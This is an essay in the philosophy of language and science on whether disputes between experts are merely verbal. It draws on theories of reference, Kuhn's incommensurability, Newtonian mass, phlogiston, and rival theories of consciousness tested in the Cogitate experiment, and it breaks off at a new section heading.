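Hilary Putnam wrote in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) that philosophers had long assumed that to know a term's meaning is to be in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines the term's extension, the set of things it applies to. They thought of the concept behind a term as a list of conditions, and held that the term applied to whatever met them all.

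If this is how words work, the critic has a good case. Suppose one naturalist defines a fish as a cold-blooded animal with gills and another defines it as any animal that swims with fins. The first says that no fish suckles its young, and the second says that some do. Only the second definition covers whales, so the two naturalists are talking about different groups of animals and both are right.

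But even on this view, different definitions can pick out the same things. Putnam mentions the old example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which differ in meaning but apply to the same animals. If two zoologists defined a term in these two ways and then argued about how long such creatures live, they would still be arguing about the same animals. The critic therefore needs to show that the definitions apply to different things, which usually requires studying the things themselves.

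### A name, a liquid and a disease

In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer to somebody even if the description speakers attach to it is false. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an obscure man named Schmidt really did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. If "Gödel" meant "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", people who use the name would have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks they would obviously have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

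On Kripke's causal account, someone gives a person a name, the name passes from speaker to speaker, and later speakers use it to refer to the person originally given it. The first speaker may use a description to identify that person, but later speakers need not know that description. Two historians could therefore describe Gödel in incompatible ways and still have a real dispute about him.

Kripke and Putnam both apply this idea to kinds of stuff. Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water, and the inhabitants, who speak English, call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. An Earthman called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth can be exact duplicates, down to their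 feelings and private thoughts. Yet Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" applies to H<sub>2</sub>O and his twin's to XYZ, just as in 1950, although their scientists would need about fifty years to discover this. If so, the two traditional assumptions cannot both be true.

According to Putnam, speakers use samples to fix what "water" applies to. Someone points to a glass and says "This is water", and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around there call by that name. Discovering whether something is the same liquid may take any amount of research. A working definition such as "the clear, tasteless liquid in lakes" only identifies the sample. XYZ fits this description but is not water, because it is a different liquid from the local stuff that fits it.

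Two chemists in 1750 could have used different, partly mistaken tests for water and still have been studying the same liquid. "Water is H<sub>2</sub>O" now works more or less as a definition, but chemists had to discover it and could not have established it by agreeing on how to use words. Putnam, following Kripke, adds that once we know water is H<sub>2</sub>O, there is no possible world where it isn't, though we can imagine evidence that would convince us we had been wrong.

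Putnam also says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has the same concept of both. His word "elm" still applies only to elms because he relies on other speakers who can tell the trees apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour.

Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues that a person's community helps determine what they think, as well as what their words mean. He imagines a patient with many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The patient tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh, and the doctor replies that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

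Burge next imagines the same man, with the same physical history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. The man is the same internally and says the same words to his doctor. But Burge argues that he has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody around him has a word for it from which he could have learned the concept. The real patient does have such beliefs. Although he defines arthritis wrongly, he and his doctor are talking about the same disease.

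Externalism is the view that meaning or thought depends partly on things outside the individual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, few philosophers in the early twenty-first century deny Burge's version. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." But McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, maintains that Burge's argument comes nowhere near showing what its proponents, both externalists and their opponents, have claimed for it.

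Disputes among experts differ from the arthritis case because experts are the people everybody else defers to. If two rheumatologists disagree about what arthritis is, they can't settle the question with a dictionary, since its definition comes from their own profession. A later argument of Burge's fits expert disputes better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it concerns somebody who fully grasps the concept of a sofa but has a non-standard theory of what sofas are. Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, develops a similar possibility with the logician's term "valid". Suppose the correct analysis is that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. If people can incompletely understand their own concepts, a competent thinker might rationally doubt this analysis and propose another. Two logicians with different definitions of "valid" would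 then have rival theories of the same thing.

Rattan also reports an objection from Kent Bach, who can see how someone might use a *word* they only half understand, but not how someone could think with a half-understood *concept*. If Bach is right, the arthritis patient's mistake is about a word. But even if Burge is wrong about thoughts, the reduction claim has a problem, because the step from different definitions to different subjects fails if people with different definitions sometimes refer to the same thing. Sawyer (2018) argues that a word can change its meaning while its subject matter stays the same, and that this stability makes genuine disagreement possible.

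### What a sample leaves open

The water in a glass is also a liquid, a hydrogen compound and a drink. When someone points to it and says "This is water", something must make the word apply to H<sub>2</sub>O and not to liquids in general. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to name the stuff *as* a member of one of the many kinds it belongs to. The obvious solution is that the speaker has some sort of kind in mind, such as a substance with a particular composition. What the word refers to then depends on a description again, though a much thinner one than a full definition of water.

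Putnam relies on the relation "same liquid", which he says holds between liquids that share their important physical properties, but he does not say how to decide which properties are important. Kripke could appeal to essentialism, the doctrine that a thing has some properties it could not have lacked. Putnam later distanced himself from that doctrine, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he thereby lost both the support for his verdict on Twin Earth and any single general notion of a substance.

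People can use all the same samples to define a word and still mean different things by it. Ishmael and Linnaeus, who disagree about whether the whale is a fish, could point to the same trout and herring. But if one takes these as samples of an outward character and the other takes them as samples of an inner biology, they will mean different things by "fish".

Sometimes the samples do not all belong to a single relevant kind. People long used "jade" for what turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions. Similarly, we can ask whether "intelligence" names one kind. Chalmers thinks that most philosophical terms, and some scientific ones such as "gene", could refer to several related things, each of which plays part of the role people want the term to play. He would replace the question "What is a belief?" with questions about which states can play which roles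 in explaining what people do. In such cases, two experts may each have correctly defined a different thing, and a critic who calls their dispute verbal may be right.

### Terms that come from a theory

Physicists introduced "positron", "neutrino" and "quark" for hypothetical things that would play certain roles in a theory, before anyone had a sample to point to. David Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, thinks the causal account has trouble with these words. On that account, "phlogiston", chemists' old word for a substance they believed burning bodies give off, might refer to air without oxygen, when in fact it refers to nothing. Papineau therefore prefers an account that Frank Ramsey, Carnap and David Lewis developed, on which such a term is shorthand for a description.

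Let T(F) be the set of assumptions that define a term F. Replace F with a variable x wherever it occurs. The definition is then

F = the one and only x such that T(x).

If exactly one thing satisfies the assumptions, F refers to it, and otherwise F refers to nothing. If T contains other theoretical terms, those become variables too, and F refers to the first member of the only sequence of things that satisfies T(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>). The formula must keep some words whose meaning does not come from the theory, or it would not tie the sequence to anything in particular.

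In Papineau's example, three assumptions might define "atom": atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, each element has its own species of atom, and different species combine in simple whole-number ratios. With this definition, "there are atoms" means that something has all three features. Chemists had to discover that this is true, and they could have found it false, so putting a theory into a definition doesn't make the theory a convention about words.

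It is hard to say which assumptions belong in T, and Papineau accepts Quine's point that for many of them there is no fact of the matter. He sorts the accepted assumptions about F into those that definitely help to define it ("yes"), those that definitely do not ("no"), and those whose status is indefinite ("perhaps"). For "atom", the three assumptions above might be "yes" assumptions, while the assumption that atoms have nuclei might be a "perhaps". The indefiniteness doesn't matter if only one kind of thing satisfies the "yes" assumptions and that kind also satisfies the "perhaps" ones. The things that meet the three conditions do have nuclei, so a chemist who includes nuclei in the definition and one who leaves them out refer to the same things.

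In a footnote, Papineau extends this to people who define a term differently. They all refer to the same thing if it alone satisfies each person's minimal definition and also satisfies each person's maximal one. This is awkward for the reduction claim because it doesn't depend on causal chains or deference. Even if descriptions fix reference, two researchers can publish different definitions and still be writing about the same thing.

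Sometimes a discovery shows that the imprecision mattered. People used to assume that a straight line was the shortest distance between two points and also that it obeyed Euclid's geometry. When physicists found that the shortest lines in physical space do not obey it, the old usage did not settle whether space had no straight lines or had some that were not Euclidean. In other cases, more than one thing satisfies the minimal definition. Both rest mass and relativistic mass, which increases with speed, fit Newton's definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter. Similarly, various stretches of DNA meet the undisputed criteria for a gene.

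Scientists then have to refine the definition, and Papineau doubts that there is generally an objective reason to choose one refinement over another. "Caloric" and "electricity" both began as names for a fluid that flows between bodies. Neither turned out to be a fluid, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric does not. He suggests that the difference may come from whether the innovators wanted to be seen as continuing the old theorists' work or as breaking with it. This is a plausible guess, but he offers no historical evidence for it. If he is right, two physicists who agreed about how heat works but argued about whether caloric exists would be having a verbal dispute.

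Papineau also describes a test for whether an assumption is part of a definition, which is to ask speakers what they would say if the assumption proved false. It is part of their definition if they would say "Then there are no Fs", but probably not if they would say "Then we were wrong about Fs", whatever they write in their papers. Anyone who suspects that two experts mean different things could ask them both this question.

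### The externalist objection

These accounts of reference suggest an argument against the reduction claim:

1. The parties to a dispute define the key term differently, but they both use it to refer to the same thing.
2. One of them asserts something about that thing and the other denies it.
3. So one of them is wrong about it.
4. So their dispute is about the thing, and not about a word.

Chalmers can accept everything except the last step. He credits Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson with pressing him on this point. In his case of the deferential campers, both sides mean the same thing by "go round" and one of them is wrong, though they agree about how the man and the squirrel move. There may be a fact about whether the man "goes round" the squirrel, but someone who doesn't know it lacks only a piece of information about English.

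Chalmers imagines a prize for the right answer about the squirrel. The parties could win it by studying how people use the phrase. A dispute about the exact position of a single particle is normally just as pointless, but if an asteroid's course depended on the particle, studying usage would not help. Someone might still value the true belief about the squirrel for its own sake, on top of all the other true beliefs. Chalmers calls such a system of values "fetishistic", though he admits he cannot settle whether some intellectual values are objectively better than others.

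The case of Burge's patient supports Chalmers here. The patient and his doctor refer to the same disease by "arthritis", and the patient is wrong about it, but he could have corrected his mistake with a dictionary. He learns nothing about his thigh except that the trouble there isn't called arthritis.

Some externalists will say that the remaining question is about the world after all, because one candidate may be what knowledge or meaning *really is*. Chalmers advises them to say instead that their candidate explains what knowledge or meaning was supposed to explain. This seems better because the claim would pass the elimination test: people can argue about whether H<sub>2</sub>O explains more than "clear, tasteless liquid" does without using the word "water".

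Chalmers's reply therefore defeats the argument as it stands, but only for parties who already agree about everything else relevant. Suppose two travellers reach Twin Earth before anyone has analysed the liquid there. One says that it is water and expects it to yield hydrogen and oxygen. The other says that it isn't and expects something else. Their dispute is substantive, even if they would define "water" differently. Once they have analysed the liquid and agreed that it is XYZ, any remaining dispute is about the word. A critic who dismisses the first dispute because it resembles the second assumes that the liquid has already been analysed.

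### When to settle the definition first

The common advice to define terms before arguing is good when researchers already know the possible meanings and only need to say which one they intend. Dr Adams and Dr Brown, who disagreed about whether a cancer drug "works", should decide at once whether they are discussing tumour size or survival, since they already know what survival is and can measure either outcome.

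Defining terms first is bad advice when experts use a word for whatever underlies a set of shared examples and nobody yet knows what that is. If the chemists of 1750 had defined water as "the clear, tasteless liquid in lakes", XYZ, Putnam's imaginary lookalike, would have counted as water. They could still have asked whether the two liquids differed, but their definition would have given them less reason to ask. They would have done better to agree on the examples and a few provisional tests, and to leave the definition until they found a case in which it made a difference. If the examples then turned out to be of two kinds, they could name each kind separately.

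## When two theories compete over the same objects

A new theory can change which objects a word applies to. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet was a star that wandered among the fixed stars, so the sun was a planet and the earth was not. Copernicus used the word for bodies that circle the sun, which made the earth a planet and excluded the sun. When a follower of Copernicus says that the earth is a planet and a follower of Ptolemy says that it isn't, they don't contradict each other if each is using the word in his own sense.

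Hardly anyone thinks these astronomers were only arguing over a word. But if a new theory changes what the old theory's terms mean, it is not obvious how the two can contradict each other. If they can't, some of the largest disputes in the history of science reduce to differences in how terms are defined.

### Two theses from 1962

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, encountered this problem in the 1940s while reading Aristotle. Whole passages about motion looked like nonsense to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, they made sense once he saw that the Greek word for motion covered growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as movement from place to place.

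In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called theories separated by a scientific revolution "incommensurable", a term Greek mathematicians had used for lengths with no common unit of measurement, such as the side and diagonal of a square. He argued that scientists before and after a revolution work on different problems and have different standards for a solution. For example, many of Newton's first readers rejected his mechanics because it did not explain why bodies attract one another, but later physicists stopped demanding an explanation. In his view, scientists also keep using old words with new meanings, and their training affects what they see, so that a Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a heavy body held back from falling.

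Paul Feyerabend published his own thesis in the same year, narrower than Kuhn's but more extreme about language. He attacked the logical empiricists, who thought that a good new theory explains an old one by letting scientists deduce the old laws from the new. Such a deduction fails if "mass" means one thing in the premises and another in the conclusion. Feyerabend argued that this happens when one fundamental theory of the whole universe replaces another. He called two such theories incommensurable if nobody can define the main concepts of one in the basic terms of the other, or connect them by a correct empirical statement. His examples included mass, length and time in Newton's and Einstein's physics. He also held that observation reports get their meaning from theories, which seems to leave no neutral language for comparing the two.

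Sankey, in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, calls the obvious difficulty the "rivalry objection". Incommensurable theories are supposed to be rivals between which scientists must choose. If they neither agree nor disagree about anything, there is no reason to choose. Dudley Shapere had made the complaint in a 1964 review of Kuhn's book, which Andersen (2006), in *How to recognize intruders in your niche*, quotes: "what are the two paradigms disagreeing about? And why does one win?" (A paradigm is roughly the theory, methods and model problems that a scientific community shares.)

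Feyerabend answered that the theories exclude each other as accounts of reality. Sankey doubts that this helps. If two accounts of reality are incompatible, some sentence from one should conflict with some sentence from the other, and it is hard to see how sentences can conflict without any shared meaning. His objection seems right, and it is enough to defeat the thesis that the *whole* vocabulary changes meaning, at least for theories that are supposed to be rivals.

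### Kuhn's later version

Kuhn spent the next three decades making his thesis more precise. He came to equate incommensurability with untranslatability, meaning that no common language can fully express both theories. He thought only small clusters of terms, mainly terms for kinds of things, prevent translation.

A theory sorts its objects into kinds. Under Kuhn's "no-overlap principle", two kinds in the same scheme can share members only if one kind includthe other, as mammals include dogs. Dogs and cats therefore can't share members. The principle matters because scientists attach laws to kinds. If an object belonged to two kinds that only partly overlapped, they would expect it to obey two sets of laws, which might conflict.

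Ptolemy's and Copernicus's categories of planets overlap in the forbidden way, since neither contains the other. Both include Mars, but only Ptolemy's includes the sun and only Copernicus's includes the earth. An astronomer therefore can't add Copernicus's category to Ptolemy's scheme. The sentence "Planets orbit the sun" is true in Copernicus's vocabulary, but in Ptolemy's it implies that the sun orbits itself.

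An astronomer could still learn both vocabularies. Kuhn compared this to being bilingual, since a person can understand two languages without finding an exact translation for every word. He also said that the terms whose meanings survive a revolution are enough to compare the theories. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that Kuhn's thesis was local from the start, applying only to some terms. Sankey thinks the local version was not evident in the 1962 book.

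Whichever reading of the book is right, the local version allows ordinary conflict between theories. Two astronomers can predict different positions for Mars on the same night, and neither prediction depends on the word "planet". Their dispute over "The earth is a planet" is not wholly verbal either, because they also disagree about whether the earth moves round the sun.

Mizrahi argues in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* that a change of reference doesn't show that two schemes are incompatible. Biologists use "kid" for a young goat and other people use it for a child, yet nobody thinks that zoology and everyday speech are incommensurable. The example shows that a change of reference isn't enough for incommensurability, but Kuhn already required more than that. Goats and children don't overlap, so one scheme can have a word for each. The two groups called "planets", however, share some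 members, and the theories attach different laws to them.

### The reply from shared reference

Israel Scheffler proposed a simpler solution in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967). The sense of a term, roughly the description that goes with it, may change while its reference stays the same. Two sentences conflict if one affirms and the other denies the same thing of the same objects, whatever descriptions the speakers have in mind. Putnam's causal account of reference seemed to explain how reference could stay the same when descriptions change. Putnam concluded that later theories are generally better descriptions of the same entities.

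Kuhn and Feyerabend replied that reference changes too, and "planet" is a fair example. Sankey's *Incommensurability* describes two repairs to the causal account that address such cases. The first allows reference to shift if scientists start applying an old term to new samples. The second requires descriptions to help fix reference, so that "phlogiston" doesn't end up naming oxygen. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* also combines causes with descriptions, since descriptions alone make reference too fragile and causes alone make it too easy.

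Sankey concludes that theories that scientists apply to the same domain always overlap somewhere in reference, and can therefore compete. But in taking the domain to be the same, Sankey assumes much of what the argument was supposed to establish, because knowing that two theories are about the same domain largely settles whether they can compete.

Andersen's deeper objection is that the causal account relies on kinds that exist in nature before anyone has a theory of them. Kuhn denied that there are any such kinds, so using them to refute him begs the question. Her own solution starts from the features people use to classify things. Rival schemes share some of these features but combine them in incompatible ways, so they put the same object in different classes and create different expectations about it. This explains how the schemes can conflict, and it doesn't assume that either one matches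 divisions that exist in nature.

McDowell shows that Kuhn only partly rejected the causal account. Kuhn thought it worked well for "gold", which people in many cultures have applied to much the same samples, but badly for "water". In 1750 being liquid was essential to water, whereas H<sub>2</sub>O can also be ice or steam. Kuhn also rejected Putnam's Twin Earth story. Modern chemistry leaves no room for a lookalike such as XYZ, so a chemist who found it there would report "Back to the drawing board!" rather than that "water" had another meaning.

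McDowell concludes that a general theory of reference can't rule out incommensurability. We have to check, for each term, whether scientists in effect renamed its samples during the revolution. But rivals can still disagree about the same objects if only some of their terms keep their reference. Kuhn allowed that the causal account lets us trace the earth, the sun and Mars through the Copernican revolution, even though the kind *planet* changed. Astronomers could therefore go on disagreeing about those bodies.

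### One word, two masses

Sometimes a term seems to refer to two things at once. Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) is about the word "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. Relativity has two quantities that could answer to it. Rest mass is the mass a body has when it is not moving relative to the observer. Relativistic mass is rest mass multiplied by a factor γ, which grows with speed:

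γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.6c, v²/c² is 0.36, the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, and γ is 1/0.8, or 1.25. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg therefore has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity. In relativity, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light (0.6c) has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg and a momentum of 0.75 kg·c. The Newtonian law is true of relativistic mass, since 1.25 kg × 0.6c is 0.75 kg·c, but false of rest mass, which gives only 0.6 kg·c.

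Newtonians also believed that a body's mass does not depend on how the observer is moving. This is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1 kg for someone travelling with it and 1.25 kg for someone who sees it pass at 0.6c.

Newtonian "mass" could refer to either rest mass or relativistic mass, and each reading makes one of the Newtonians' two central beliefs about mass true and the other false. At ordinary speeds they had no reason to choose, since at 300 metres per second the two masses of a one-kilogram body differ by about half a billionth of a gram. Field concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which quantity they meant. He called this partial denotation, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as the view that Newtonian "mass" partially refers to both quantities.

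The idea needs a rule for when a sentence containing "mass" is true. We evaluate the sentence twice, giving the word one of its two candidates throughout and then the other. The sentence is true if it comes out true both times, false if it comes out false both times, and neither if the results differ.

By this rule, "A proton has more mass than an electron moving at the same speed" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "Mass is the same in every frame" are each neither true nor false. But joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, because no single quantity has both properties. Newtonian physics can therefore be mistaken even when none of its separate statements about mass is definitely false.

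Most physicists now use "mass" to mean rest mass. They adopted this usage after relativity, so it is weak evidence about what a physicist in 1800 referred to by the word.

A Newtonian and a relativist can disagree without first settling whether they mean the same thing by "mass". They can choose a body that balances the standard kilogram when both are at rest, then predict its momentum at 0.6c. The Newtonian answer is about 1.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> kg m/s and the relativistic answer is about 2.25 × 10<sup>8</sup> kg m/s. Both predictions are about the body identified by the balance, so they can't both be right. Nobody will run this test on a kilogram, but physicists routinely do it with particles.

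### Priestley's air

Philip Kitcher's *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) treats a term from chemistry differently. Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury, the powder that forms when mercury is heated in air, and collected the gas that came off. According to the lecture slides *Chemical Revolution*, candles flared in the gas and recently suffocated mice revived. Priestley called the gas, which we now call oxygen, "dephlogisticated air" because it seemed able to take up more phlogiston from burning things than common air could.

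If Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" always meant "air without phlogiston", it referred to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. Priestley would then never have said anything true about the gas he had collected. If the phrase always referred to oxygen, his theory that the gas was air deprived of phlogiston was at least about a real substance, but it is hard to explain what was wrong with the term.

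Kitcher's solution was to look at particular uses of a term. Priestley was referring to oxygen when he reported that dephlogisticated air was good to breathe, because oxygen was the gas he had made and breathed. But he referred to nothing when he used the phrase for whatever remains once phlogiston has left the air. Sankey adopts this idea and adds that the scientists themselves may not notice the difference, thinking they have several ways of picking out one substance.

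Field argues that a Newtonian's word "mass" refers partially to two quantities at once, whereas Kitcher argues that Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen on some occasions and to nothing on others. Kitcher's account fits Priestley's laboratory reports well. It is less convincing when Priestley had both the sample and the theory in mind, which must have been often. In those cases, a historian who picks the reference that makes Priestley right risks deciding the matter by what we now believe.

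Both accounts slow down a critic who wants to call a dispute verbal, because the critic has to go through the sentences the two sides dispute and ask what each is about.

### Three conditions for competition

These cases suggest what two theories need in order to compete:

1. Their supporters can identify a common subject without relying on either theory.
2. They are asking the same question about that subject.
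3. Their answers can't both be right.

The objects that both theories describe must be identifiable without the disputed term, because that term may refer to two things, as "mass" does, or to nothing. Examples of such objects are a vessel of gas and a body on a balance. The description used to identify them only has to be neutral between the two theories, so it does not require the neutral observation language that Feyerabend rejected, which was meant to be free of all theory.

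Bishop (1991), in *Why the Semantic Incommensurability Thesis Is Self-Defeating*, argues that two theories can compete over the same objects if both sides can refer to those objects without assuming either theory. Newton thought that light consists of particles, while Robert Hooke and Christiaan Huygens thought that it consists of waves. In the nineteenth century, experimenters found that the shadow of a small round obstacle can have a bright spot at its centre, which was strong evidence for waves. People can use "light" for what comes from the sun and casts shadows, and leave open what it is made of. If the word had to mean "particles of a certain sort" to one side and "waves" to the other, the two sides could never have made conflicting predictions about the spot. Bishop grants for the sake of argument that a theory can fix both the meaning and the reference of its terms, and denies only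 that it does so every time somebody uses them.

A defender of incommensurability could say that "shadow" and "bright" depend on theory too. Bishop replies that a mild disagreement about the nature of shadows doesn't stop people from talking about the same shadow, though he admits that this is an appeal to intuition. Anyone who doubts it would have to explain how the experimenters agreed on where to look.

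Two theories compete only if they cannot both be right. A geologist and a sculptor can study the same block of marble without competing. Even two answers to the same question can be compatible. If one engineer says that a bridge fell because of rust and another says that it fell because of an overloaded lorry, both may be right. They compete only if one denies the other's explanation, for example by saying that the rust made no difference.

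#### Phlogiston and oxygen

The phlogiston and oxygen theories meet all three conditions. Chemists on both sides could heat mercury in a closed vessel and weigh the product. They could ask what passes between the metal and the air when the metal turns to calx. Georg Stahl's followers answered that phlogiston leaves the metal, while Antoine Lavoisier answered that part of the air combines with the metal and no phlogiston leaves it.

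At first the evidence did not clearly favour either side. Chang reports in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that Kitcher accepts this but thinks the phlogiston theory could not account for the evidence of the 1780s, especially the weights. A hundred grams of mercury make about 108 grams of calx, which is hard to explain if the metal has only lost phlogiston. To explain the gain, some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight.

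Mizrahi points out that phlogiston theorists would have done better to say that the metal loses phlogiston *and* gains oxygen. He sees the two concepts as compatible because the existence of one substance does not rule out the other. He may be right about the concepts, but the mixed theory still contradicts Lavoisier about whether phlogiston leaves the metal, and it contradicts anyone who says that nothing enters the metal. Whether two theories compete depends on whether their claims conflict, which can happen even when the substances they mention could both exist.

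The competition also doesn't depend on whether "phlogiston" refers to anything. Sankey argues that two theories can disagree using a term that refers to nothing, as long as it would refer to the same thing in both if it referred at all. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, thinks that some terms of the phlogiston theory can be regarded as referring, and that the theory got part of the causal structure right. Even on his view, Lavoisier and the phlogiston chemists disagreed about the weighing.

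#### Astrophysics and immunology

Andersen uses astrophysics and immunology as her example of theories with no common subject. Nobody therefore has to choose between an account of how stars form and an account of how the body fights infection, however hard it might be to translate one into the other.

Two fields can share vocabulary without being rivals. Astrophysics and health physics have many concepts in common, including those of nuclei and radiation. But as Andersen says, astrophysics studies how heavy elements form, health physics studies how radiation affects tissue, and they don't offer conflicting expectations about any object. The example also counts against using incommensurability as a test of rivalry, since Kuhn came to think that specialties that have grown apart can be incommensurable and still coexist peacefully.

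#### Why the warbler left

The biologist Ernst Mayr asked in 1961 why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. A physiologist can answer that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and that cold air arrived that night. An evolutionary biologist can answer that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so birds that tended to leave had more descendants.

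The two biologists study the same bird and ask their question in the same words, but they have different explananda (the things their theories set out to explain). One wants to know why this bird left on that night and not a week earlier. The other wants to know why warblers leave at all, when nearby owls stay for the winter. Both answers can be right. An argument over which is the "real" reason would probably be verbal, and the word to bar would be "reason".

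Evolutionary and physiological explanations can still conflict, though they are not rivals merely because both begin with "The warbler left because". Suppose the evolutionary biologist claims that natural selection shaped an inherited response to day length, and the physiologist finds that warblers do not respond to day length at all. They are then giving incompatible answers to the same question about how the bird works.

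### Theories of consciousness

With consciousness, it is hard even to tell whether the conditions hold. In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), Ned Block called it a "mongrel concept" because people use the word for several different things. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to see red or have a headache. A mental state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action.

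Block offers cases to show that experience and access might occur separately. In one, you are deep in conversation and suddenly realise that a drill has been pounding outside for some time. Perhaps you experienced the noise all along but had no access to it until then. His case of access without experience starts from blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. Block imagines someone who learns to make such guesses without prompting. The knowledge that there is an X on the left just comes to him, and he can use it, but he has no visual experience of the X.

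Ned Block thinks that confusing experience with access to information has led to bad arguments. For example, a thirsty blindsight patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field, and some theorists infer that the function of experience must be to make information available for rational action. But the patient seems to lack access as well as experience, and the lack of access could explain why the patient doesn't reach, so the case doesn't show what experience contributes.

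Block's distinction between experience and access shows how two leading theories of consciousness could fail to compete. Critics can deny that experience ever occurs without access, in which case "consciousness" may name one thing after all. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is a theory of experience. It identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts act on one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately, and its supporters expect to find the basis of human consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, a content becomes conscious when a network including the prefrontal cortex suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. The theorists call this "ignition". The theory sounds very much like an account of access, though its supporters mean it as an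 account of consciousness generally.

#### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium's 2025 paper in *Nature*, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested the two theories together. Supporters of both theories helped researchers who supported neither to design the test, and registered their predictions in advance.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture was easy to see and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button only for a few rare targets, so that the researchers could separate brain activity due to seeing a picture from activity due to reporting it. The researchers tested 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The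 other 34 were patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | Mainly at the back; the prefrontal cortex adds nothing essential | The prefrontal cortex must carry it | Both regions carried information about the category of picture, but the prefrontal cortex carried little about finer details |
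| How does activity change while the picture is on? | It continues at the back for as long as the picture does | Ignition when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some areas at the back tracked the duration; ignition at the end was generally missing |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some synchrony between frontal and visual areas |

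Each theory did badly on a prediction that its supporters had called important. The missing synchrony was a problem for integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by how the parts of a network are connected. The main problem for workspace theory was the missing ignition when the picture vanished. If conscious content changes only when the workspace updates, the workspace should have updated then.

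The electrodes covered only part of each brain, so supporters could argue that the recordings may have missed the synchrony. They could also argue that the participants, who had no reason to care when a picture disappeared, may not have been conscious of the moment it did. Either reply could be true, but both would have been more persuasive if made before the results came in.

Another objection is that everybody could see every picture, so the researchers had no unseen pictures for comparison. The brain processes a good deal of visual information unconsciously, so a region could carry information about a face without being involved in the experience of seeing it.

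Critics of integrated information theory had a different complaint. In a 2023 open letter, more than a hundred researchers called the theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had tested particular theorists' predictions, which did not really follow from the theory's core ideas. This could easily turn into an argument about what counts as "the theory". In *Scientific Theory Eliminativism*, Vickers noticed that philosophers who disagreed about whether classical electrodynamics is inconsistent had different sets of assumptions in mind. To avoid such arguments, he advises dropping the theory's name, listing some assumptions, showing what follows from them and explaining why that matters. Here the list would include the theory's core claims and assumptions about how the back of the brain is wired. If lasting synchrony follows from the whole list and does not occur, something on the list is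 false. If it doesn't follow, the critics are right that the result leaves the core untouched.

#### Can agreed predictions replace an agreed definition?

For some purposes, experts can test rival theories without first agreeing on definitions. The two camps agreed on what would count as a failure for each theory without defining "consciousness", and each theory then failed in part. Both were studying something anyone could identify, the brain of a person looking at a clearly visible face, and they agreed on what to measure. Writing a definition first might have delayed them for years and would probably have favoured one side.

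But agreed predictions do not show that the theories are rivals, because most of the predictions in the table could have come true together. Activity at the back of the brain could have lasted as long as the picture, with sustained synchrony there, while the prefrontal cortex ignited when the picture appeared and again when it disappeared. Each camp would then have claimed a success, and Block could have said that one had found the basis of experience and the other the basis of access.

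The camps did contradict each other over whether consciousness requires the prefrontal cortex. The recordings bear on this only indirectly, because finding information in a region does not show that experience depends on it. A more direct test would be to find someone with the right activity at the back of the brain and no ignition at the front, and check whether that person was having an experience. The usual way to check is to ask, but people can only report experiences they have access to.

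## Disputes about what a word should mean

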